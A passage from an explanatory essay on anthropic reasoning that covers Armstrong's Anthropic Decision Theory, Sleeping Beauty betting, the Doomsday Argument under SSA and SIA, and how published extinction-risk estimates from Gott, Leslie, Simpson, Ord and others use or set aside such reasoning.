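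The usual ways of checking a probability don't help here. Over many repetitions, heads comes up in half of the experiments but accounts for only a third of the awakenings, and Armstrong sees no neutral reason to prefer either count. Philosophers also often defend a probability by showing that anyone who rejects it will accept bets that are certain to lose, but whether Beauty loses depends on how much she cares about money her other self wins.

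So suppose that every time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers which price x she would want her later selves to accept. If she adds up the welfare of all her selves, tails counts twice, and her expected gain is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

This is positive when the price x is below £2/3. If she averages their welfare instead, her expected gain is 1/2 − x, so she should pay no more than £1/2. She bets like a believer in SIA in the first case and like a believer in SSA in the second, but the chance of tails is 50% in both calculations.

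The average also depends on whom Beauty counts. If she includes a large outside population, an extra copy of her hardly changes the total number of people, and the most she would pay rises to almost £2/3. Armstrong compares this to how SSA's answers change with the reference class.

Selfish people are harder to classify. In one version, heads creates one person, either Beauty or Snow White, and tails creates both. They are identical except for their names. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she gives no weight to a world containing only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind if only one such person exists, but only about herself if there are two.

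| Preferences | Expected gain | Top price | Bets as under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up everyone's welfare | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 | SIA |
| Physically selfish | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 | SIA |
| Averages the copies' welfare | 1/2 − x | £1/2 | SSA |
| Psychologically selfish | 1/2 − x | £1/2 | SSA |

In this version, nobody exists on Sunday to make a plan. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that if two problems have the same agents, options, probabilities and consequences, the agents should make the same choices in both, however the problems came about. For selfish agents, Armstrong also assumes that only the possible joint choices and their payoffs matter.

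### Linked decisions

All these prices assume that the copies choose alike. Armstrong uses the term "linking" for a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who both believe it make choices that fit it. For identical copies, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because copies who believed it would still reason in the same way and make the same choice.

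An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each possible world. Armstrong describes ADT as Wei Dai's more general updateless decision theory applied to these puzzles. In updateless decision theory, agents choose the policy that looks best before they consider any evidence.

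Agents don't have to be identical to link their choices. Suppose that Beauty's selves will spend their winnings on a shared cause, and that each has a 50% chance of finding the coupon worth 5p more than its face value. They can link their choices if the price is below about 67p or above about 72p. Between those prices, if each self assumes that they all choose alike, one who values the coupon at the extra 5p would buy it and one who doesn't would refuse, so the assumption could be false.

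Agents who differ from one another may also disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating. Armstrong assumes that some fair division exists and admits that ADT is incomplete without one. This is a large gap if the agents are civilisations on different planets.

### Betting on survival

For the Doomsday Argument, Armstrong imagines a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if X happens, an event that would ensure humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event Y happens. Both events have probability p. The number of humans who ever live is Ω if humanity survives and a smaller number ω if it doesn't.

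An average utilitarian, who wants the highest average welfare, divides the £1 by the total population. The survival coupon pays only in the populous history, so it is worth p/Ω. The other coupon can pay in either history, and is worth

$$p\left[\frac{p}{\Omega}+\frac{1-p}{\omega}\right]$$

If p is 1/2 and the populations are Olum's 200 trillion and 200 billion, the coupon on Y is worth about 500 times as much as the coupon on survival. A total utilitarian counts the full £1 however many people there are, so values each coupon at £0.50.

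If you mistook the average utilitarian for a total utilitarian, you would infer from these bets that they thought survival very unlikely. Armstrong's 2017 post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* gives a formula for this apparent probability:

$$p'=\frac{p/\Omega}{p/\Omega+(1-p)/\omega}$$

In the example it comes to about 0.1%. SSA gives the same probability of survival after you learn your birth rank, which is the Doomsday Argument's result. But the average utilitarian used a probability of 50% throughout. They prefer the coupon on Y because £1 raises the average more when fewer people ever live, and they would prefer it even if a perfectly reliable source had told them the chance of survival was 50%. Armstrong therefore concludes that there is "no actual increased risk".

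A reader of the post asked whether we must still behave as if the risk were higher. Armstrong answered that a consistent average utilitarian must, that a total utilitarian need not, and that the case of selfish people is more complicated. ADT therefore explains average utilitarians' doomsday behaviour differently without changing it.

The example gives little support to the more novel parts of ADT, because one person chooses one coupon, nobody's decisions are linked, and the whole effect comes from dividing by population. Armstrong's 2018 post *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* gives the same explanation for a version of Bostrom's exploding-star case. An average utilitarian likes the plan to multiply after the disaster because the newcomers would dilute the suffering, and need not believe that the plan makes the disaster less likely. This preference is unattractive,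 but less puzzling than the belief that a population policy is evidence about whether a star will explode.

### The presumptuous philosopher's bets

ADT gives a similar result for Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who is sure of the theory with more observers before anyone does the experiment. Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. A total utilitarian philosopher will bet on the larger universe at odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, because in that universe all the others make the same bet and win too. The philosopher's credence in each theory is still 50%. A selfish philosopher doesn't care about the other winners and, according to Armstrong, bets at even odds.

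That last step doesn't always hold. Even odds are right for a psychologically selfish philosopher. But a physically selfish one ignores any universe that doesn't contain them, so they should bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, for the same reason the physically selfish Beauty pays £2/3.

The total utilitarian philosopher would also still act presumptuously by betting against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Many people find those gambles strange too, so ADT explains the philosopher's behaviour without making it much easier to accept.

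The same reasoning lets total utilitarians act as if SIA's conclusions about the cosmos were true. Suppose that world w has prior probability P(w) and contains N copies of you, and that one copy's choice does an amount of good u there. An ADT agent ranks options by

$$\sum_w P(w)\,N_w\,u_w$$

With SIA you would divide the same sum by a constant, which leaves the ranking of your options unchanged. Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares two universes, one with a civilisation for every 10²⁰ stars and the other with a civilisation for every 10³⁰. Your choice takes effect ten billion times as often in the first, so you should act as if civilisations were common even if you think the two universes equally likely.

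It is a mistake to count the copies twice, though. Tristan Cook, who also prefers decisions to anthropic probabilities, warns in *Anthropics* that anyone who uses SIA and also treats their choice as controlling every copy can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose. If Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also counts both purchases, she will pay up to 80p for the coupon. If she buys a ticket on Sunday at the fair price of 62.5p that pays £1.25 on heads, and then buys the coupon for 75p each time she wakes, she loses 12.5p whichever way the coin lands.

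ADT and SIA don't always agree, even for total utilitarians. In a comment on Finnveden's essay, Armstrong compares a theory on which only Earth can have life, and certainly does, with one on which every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the Earth-only theory by two to one, because that theory makes life on Earth twice as likely. A total utilitarian using ADT also counts people on other planets who reason as we do, even if their circumstances are different, and so gives much more weight to the theory with widespread life. How much more depends on how similar two reasoners must be for their decisions to be linked, which is not easy to work out from the definition of a linking.

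In his 2018 post, Armstrong also translates Grace's SIA doomsday argument into a decision problem. Suppose the Great Filter is equally likely to be behind us or ahead of us. If it is behind us, we are safe; if it is ahead, we have a 99% chance of dying out within ten years. You can do some good now or a larger amount in twenty years. If you consider only your own civilisation, you should wait if the later good is at least about twice as large. A total utilitarian whose choice is linked with those of many more civilisations if the filter is ahead should wait only if the later good is at least about 100 times as large.

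So a total utilitarian can avoid the ordinary Doomsday Argument but still have to act as if a late filter were likely. Finnveden shows this doesn't hold for every decision. If no civilisation ever leaves its planet, far more copies of us are making the choice, but each can affect a far smaller part of the future. For someone who cares mainly about the very long run, these effects roughly cancel, so the prior estimates should guide the decision. The late filter then matters mostly for near-term choices, such as whether to buy mosquito nets now.

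### Does the extra risk disappear?

Armstrong says that ADT removes the extra risk in the Doomsday Argument. But an ADT agent starts with the outsider's probability of survival and doesn't update it on birth rank, and the dispute is about whether to make that update. Beauty has a good reason to leave it out, because on Sunday she would want her later selves to bet that way. Nobody made such a plan for humanity before the first humans existed, so applying ADT to extinction rests on Armstrong's principle that the origin of a problem doesn't matter. Someone who believes that birth rank is real evidence can reject that principle, or deny that the outsider's probability is the right one to use.

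One commenter on the 2018 post, who had cited ADT with approval, made the related objection that the Doomsday Argument is about what to believe, that a preference for average or total welfare plays no part in it, and that betting on doom is different from believing in it. Armstrong reported that journals had rejected the paper partly because their reviewers were committed to treating the subject as a matter of probability.

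Armstrong answered similar complaints by arguing that anthropic probabilities have no clear meaning. A probability is roughly what you expect to see, but if you have copies, it isn't clear who "you" refers to, or how to add up the copies' mistakes. This argument works well for Sleeping Beauty. It seems weaker for extinction, since each possible history contains just one person with your birth rank, and whether humanity survives is not a question about which copy you are.

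A forecaster still has to report a probability. Armstrong addresses this in *Anthropics and Fermi* with scoring rules, which reward forecasts so that honest ones do best on average. A forecaster who wants the highest total score for all the observers in each universe should report SIA's probability, while one who wants the highest average score should report SSA's. Armstrong thinks neither aim is better.

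The choice between the total and the average may matter less for someone who knows their birth rank. If your forecast is linked only to those of people with the same rank, each history contains one such forecast, and both the total and the average lead you to report the prior. You get the doomsday shift only if you average over everyone who ever lives, including people whose forecasts yours can't affect. Armstrong regards the linked forecasts as the natural reference class, which favours reporting the prior.

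A critic replied that you can decide to bet as if a lucky penny lands heads 99% of the time, but it will still land heads about half the time, so how you choose to bet doesn't tell you what you will see. Armstrong answered that a bad prior would spoil any method, and that an ADT agent with a reasonable prior would learn from the tosses. The exchange led to another post, *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*. It describes a repeatable game whose players could learn from their memories whether to value their copies as SSA or SIA recommends, but no one could collect such a record about human extinction.

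In *Solving the Doomsday argument* (2019), Armstrong argues that SSA and SIA answer different questions. He imagines many universes, half with small human populations and half with large ones. One question is what proportion of the people with your birth rank live in small universes, and the answer is half. The other question is what happens if a time traveller picks one human at random from each universe. Among the universes where that person has your birth rank, nearly all are small. Armstrong says that the Doomsday Argument fails because no time traveller picked us. This is a clear way to put Olum's result, but it won't persuade a defender of SSA, who never claimed that a real selection took place.

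Probably the most serious objection is in the comments on that post. Imagine two infinite universes, one where almost all civilisations die young and one where many fill galaxies. Then imagine two more that match these, except that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang is ten times hotter than ours, though a few civilisations mismeasure it by chance and get our value. We want to conclude that we are not in one of the hotter universes. Counting people with our evidence doesn't help, because there are infinitely many in all four. We could instead compare proportions, since people with our evidence make up a much smaller proportion of observers in the hotter universes. But people at our early stage also make up a smaller proportion where civilisations fill galaxies, so by the same method we would conclude that most civilisations die young. This is a form of the universal doomsday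 argument, in which our early position is evidence that civilisations in general are short-lived.

ADT cannot easily avoid this problem. Armstrong notes in his paper that the theory still works with infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how much utility an agent can count. According to the critic, all four universes would then reach the limit, and the agent could not tell them apart. Armstrong suggested counting only what lies within about 20 million light-years of each observer, while conceding that "the infinite case is not solved". The critic doubted that anyone cares as much about people a million light-years away as about people on Earth, but not at all about people a trillion light-years away.

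## How do estimates of extinction risk use or set aside doomsday reasoning?

Anyone who publishes an estimate of extinction risk has to decide whether our place in history should affect it. Richard Gott based a forecast on our place in history. If you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of that lifetime. In that case, its remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

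### Gott's missing factor

Gott at first used no prior. Later he added a "vague" one, under which a lifetime T is as likely to fall within any one factor of ten as within any other. This means a prior proportional to 1/T. The chance of observing something at exactly its present age is also proportional to 1/T, so the result is proportional to 1/T². The chance that it ends within a further time x is then

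$$P(\text{ends within }x)=\frac{x}{x+t_{\text{past}}}$$

Olum objects that nobody holds this prior. Gott suggested ruling out lifetimes longer than 10^5,000,000 years so that the probabilities add up to one. With that limit, the prior implies that the Berlin Wall, when it went up in 1961, had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

Gott also left out a selection effect: things with a longer lifetime T are more likely to be around when you look, which adds a factor of T. This cancels the factor of 1/T that comes from assuming you are looking at a random moment in the lifetime. You are left with the prior, except that you can rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age. Olum's example is a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory. Physicists know how the lifetimes of such nuclei are distributed, and how long a nucleus will last doesn't depend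 on its age. The calculation gives this result only if it includes the factor of T. Nobody disputes the factor here, because all the nuclei really exist. For humanity, including it amounts to assuming SIA, unless many civilisations actually exist.

Gott's predictions have nevertheless done quite well, and Olum looked at Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 to find out why. Among the longer runs, the number of shows falls off roughly as 1/T^1.7, where T is the length of the run. This is close to 1/T², the prior that would make Gott's two mistakes cancel. The method does worse for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78% of such shows did.

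The forecast for humanity also depends on whether you count years or people. About 70 billion people had been born, so by the same method Gott expected between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion more to be born. At today's birth rate of about 140 million a year, the formula gives a 17% chance that humanity ends within a century, compared with 0.05% if you count years.

Olum doubts that either count has much to do with the danger. He argues that we are at risk now because we have the technology to destroy ourselves and lack good safeguards, however long it took us to reach this point. If we survive this period we may well colonise the galaxy, so a sensible prior would have two peaks, one for early extinction and one for a very long future, which Gott's smooth curve doesn't allow.

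### Leslie's adjustment

John Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, starts from particular threats: nuclear war, engineered diseases, ozone loss, runaway greenhouse warming, accidents in physics experiments, self-copying nanomachines and computers that might replace us. The article gives reasons to worry about each but no separate probabilities. Leslie's overall "guesstimate" was a 5% risk of extinction within five centuries, which he raised to 40% because of the Doomsday Argument.

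Leslie's book, published a month later, gave a figure of 30%. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports that this figure also started from 5%. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, says that Leslie chose not to combine the probabilities of the separate threats.

Neither increase is as large as the argument seems to require. Going from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13, and going to 30% multiplies them by about 8. But in his own article, Leslie says that about one in ten of all humans would be our contemporaries if humanity ended soon, and perhaps one in 10,000 if it lasted for many more centuries. Those fractions differ by a factor of a thousand, and multiplying the odds by that much would raise 5% to 98%.

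Leslie may have held back because he thinks the world is probably indeterministic. If nothing yet settles how many people will live, it is harder to treat yourself as a random draw from all of them. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) says that people who accept the doomsday argument, even weakened for this reason, will re-estimate the threats. Both the original 5% and how far to weaken the argument are matters of judgement.

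### If there are many civilisations

Both forecasts treat humanity as if it were alone. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin considered how the Doomsday Argument changes if the universe contains infinitely many civilisations, as the leading theory of its early expansion implies. Some of these civilisations die out early and others spread through their galaxies. They argued that, even under SSA, you should then reason as if you were chosen at random from the members of all these civilisations.

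Most people live in long-lived civilisations, so before you consider your birth rank, you are probably in one. But each civilisation, long-lived or not, has only one person with your birth rank, so once you learn your rank, the chance that your civilisation is short-lived equals the fraction of civilisations that are. This is the same cancellation as in Olum's argument, but it doesn't need SIA because every person in this calculation is real.

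The traditional argument therefore fails in such a universe, but the universal doomsday argument replaces it. We don't know what fraction of civilisations are long-lived. If the fraction were large, almost everybody would live late in a huge civilisation, and it would be surprising to find ourselves so early. Our early position is evidence that most civilisations end early, and so that ours probably will too.

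This doomsday argument raises the estimated risk from some dangers but not others. It gives no reason to think a particular asteroid is more likely to be on course for Earth, because that asteroid would threaten only us. But it does raise the probability that planetary systems like ours generally form with more asteroids than astronomers believe, since that would endanger civilisations everywhere. Knobe and colleagues conclude that you should worry more about large numbers of undetected asteroids than about the orbit of any one.

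Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out how strong the effect is. They disagreed among themselves about SIA and set it aside for the paper. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived, and let R be the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. The share of all people who find themselves at an early stage like ours is

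$$P(\text{early}\mid f)=\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

You multiply your prior for each value of f by this share, rescale, and take the average of f. When R is large, the chance that our civilisation will be long-lived comes to about

$$P(\text{long}\mid\text{early})\approx\left[\int_0^1\frac{P(f)}{f+1/R}\,df\right]^{-1}$$

If every value of f is equally likely at first and R is a million, the universal argument puts our chance of survival at about 1/ln R, or 7%. Under SIA the chance stays at 1/2, because the extra weight for universes with more people cancels the update. The traditional argument, starting from the same 1/2, gives about one in a million. The universal argument is much milder because it allows civilisations to have different fates. If you were sure that either all of them survive or none do, it would also give about one in a million.

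The formula above is very sensitive to the prior. It is close to one divided by the average of 1/f, which depends heavily on the smallest values of f, whereas under SIA your estimate is the ordinary average of f. For example, if you think there is one chance in a million that only a billionth of civilisations survive, the formula puts your own chance of survival at no more than about one in a thousand.

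Gerig and colleagues show this with two models in which civilisations face an unknown number of threats and half of them survive each threat. In the Gaussian model, the probability of facing N threats is proportional to exp(−N²/25), which falls steeply. In the exponential model, it is proportional to (3/4)^N, which falls more slowly. The table gives the chance of long survival in each model.

| Prior | R | Before the update, and under SIA | Universal argument | Traditional argument |
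|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every f equally likely | 10⁶ | 50% | 7% | 1 in a million |
| Gaussian number of threats | 10⁹ | about 40% | 2% | under 1 in a billion |
| Exponential number of threats | 10⁹ | 40% | 0.0004% | under 1 in a billion |

(The paper gives starting chances of about 80% for the last two models, but its own formulas give about 40%. For the exponential model, the sum is 0.25/0.625.)

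The two models with unknown threats give almost the same initial chance of survival, but their final chances differ by a factor of about 5,000. The difference comes from possibilities that hardly affect the initial figure, such as facing exactly 20 threats, which only about one civilisation in a million would survive. The probability of facing that many is about 0.08% in the exponential model and one in 40 million in the Gaussian one. Nobody has evidence about existential threats that could distinguish between probabilities like these.

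Gerig and colleagues think giving every survival rate equal weight is a reasonable way to express our ignorance, and they conclude that the odds of long survival are poor but not hopeless. But the odds depend on how you apply this weighting. If you apply it separately to each of two independent threats, the chance of long survival falls from 25% to about 1%.

### A risk of 0.2% a year

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, estimates a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, or 13% by 2100. Simpson says the result is the same under SSA and SIA, which would be surprising if Olum is right that SIA cancels the doomsday argument.

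In Simpson's model, each civilisation is an urn and each observer is a numbered ball. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one, and its number is your birth rank. A large urn contributes more balls, but at most one of them has your number, so the two effects cancel for any single urn. This leaves a factor of 1/μ, where μ is the average civilisation size. The factor favours universes with small civilisations, as in the universal doomsday argument.

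Simpson then assumes that civilisation sizes follow a power law and uses a prior under which their minimum size could have any order of magnitude. This makes the probability that our civilisation reaches a total size N proportional to 1/N², the same curve as Gott's. With about 100 billion people born so far, the median forecast is another 100 billion births, which would take about 700 years at the present rate.

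Simpson thinks SIA makes no difference because a large total number of observers can come from a few large civilisations or from many small ones, so a preference for a larger total gives no information about their size. This is true only if the total is independent of how large civilisations grow.

Suppose the universe contains 200 quadrillion observers. If civilisations have 200 billion members each, there are a million civilisations, and if they have 200 trillion each, there are a thousand. A million people have your birth rank in the first case and a thousand in the second. So even under SIA, you should favour small civilisations by a thousand to one.

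Suppose instead that there are a million civilisations in either case. The universe with large civilisations then has a thousand times as many observers, so SIA gives it a thousand times the weight. This exactly cancels Simpson's factor of 1/μ, because a million people have your birth rank whichever universe is real.

The second assumption seems much more natural, because the number of planets where intelligent life appears depends on astronomy and biology, not on how long civilisations last. Simpson's result holds under SIA only because the prior already links short histories to more civilisations.

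If you make the number of civilisations independent of their size and keep Simpson's other assumptions, the probability of each size N under SIA is proportional to 1/N, not 1/N². These probabilities don't add up to a finite total, so you can't calculate an annual risk without choosing a maximum size for a civilisation. Simpson fairly objects that SIA has this problem with such priors. But that is a reason to use a better prior, such as one based on estimates of the actual dangers, and it doesn't restore the 0.2% figure.

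Simpson also argues that your birth rank rules out every civilisation too small to contain you, which removes most of the probability in any broad prior. This is correct, but people who estimate the risk of nuclear war already know that 100 billion people have been born. Ruling out histories that ended before now does not make a short future more likely than a long one.

### Our apparent importance

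The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a separate argument for expecting early extinction in *Doomsday rings twice*. It starts from the view, shared by Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that humanity will be much safer if it survives. People alive now would then have an extraordinary influence on the future. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them would make to the value of human history, whether or not they take it.

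Mogensen's example compares a short history of 100 billion humans, ending in early extinction, with a long one of 100 trillion. In both, the ten billion people who live through the dangerous period are the most important. They make up 10% of humanity in the short history and 0.01% in the long one. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), finding that you are one of them therefore favours the short history by a thousand to one, which raises a 5% credence in early extinction to 98%.

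Mogensen thinks SIA can't cancel this argument, even though it looks like the Doomsday Argument with importance in place of birth rank, because you have already used SIA to cancel something else. You know that you are here now, and that exactly one person is at this place and time in either history. Under SSA, that alone favours the short history by a thousand to one, which cancels SIA's thousand-to-one preference for the long history. Learning your birth rank then adds nothing, because a place and time that exists even in the short history must be an early one. But "I am here now" doesn't tell you that you are important. Mogensen therefore treats your importance as new evidence, and says that using SIA again to cancel it would be double counting.

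The example's own numbers count against this step. Once you know that your place and time exist even in the short history, you know you are among the first 100 billion people. The same ten billion of those people are important in both histories. Your chance of being important is therefore 10% either way, so learning that you are important should not change how likely you think each history is. Neal's rule of counting the people who share your evidence also leaves the risk at 5%.

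Someone who accepts SSA without SIA can't dismiss the argument so easily. Mogensen considers whether the risk might stay at its present level, which would make our period ordinary, but a constant risk of 15% a century gives a better than even chance of extinction within 450 years. Mogensen leans instead towards doubting that we have much influence over the distant future. Having little influence would make us less special without making extinction more likely, but it might also weaken the case for spending a lot on prevention, a question Mogensen leaves open.

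### Estimates from particular dangers

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes two ways to estimate the chance of an existential disaster, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The direct way is to give each possible disaster a probability and add them up. The indirect way is to use general facts about our situation, such as the absence of visible aliens. Bostrom discusses the Doomsday Argument among the indirect methods, but says applying it to our case "would be a mistake" because some of the conditions it needs don't hold.

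He still uses other anthropic reasoning. For example, he warns that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence that humanity is resilient, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where they survived. He weighs the direct and indirect considerations together and concludes that it would be misguided to put the risk below 25%. He presents this as a subjective opinion and doesn't say how much each consideration contributed.

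Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Ord puts the risk from AI that doesn't share our goals at about one in ten. He starts from the view, common among experts when he wrote, that AI had a roughly even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. He offers the numbers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. An interview published with the book, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, also covers natural risks, climate change, biological threats, nuclear war and AI separately.

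These grounds don't depend on birth rank, but Ord doesn't reject anthropic reasoning. He later worked with Olson on the model that used SIA to lower the estimated chance that civilisations expand.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They compared ten methods and informally rated each for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and practical value. Doomsday-style arguments scored "High" for ease of use and "Very Low" on the other three criteria. One reason is that their results vary so much, from a less than 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century.

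Beard and colleagues still think these arguments can help in choosing a prior. In most sciences a poor prior matters little, because plenty of later evidence corrects it. There is very little evidence about human extinction, so the prior has much more influence on the final estimate. This is a reasonable use of the arguments, but it brings back the dispute about SIA, since under SIA your birth rank gives you no reason to change the prior you would otherwise have had.

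Anthropic effects also matter for estimates based on historical records. If an asteroid or a pandemic had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to observe it, so the record may make such disasters look rarer than they are. Beard and colleagues note that Max Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this when they estimated the risk from particle physics experiments, but that most other estimates ignore it.
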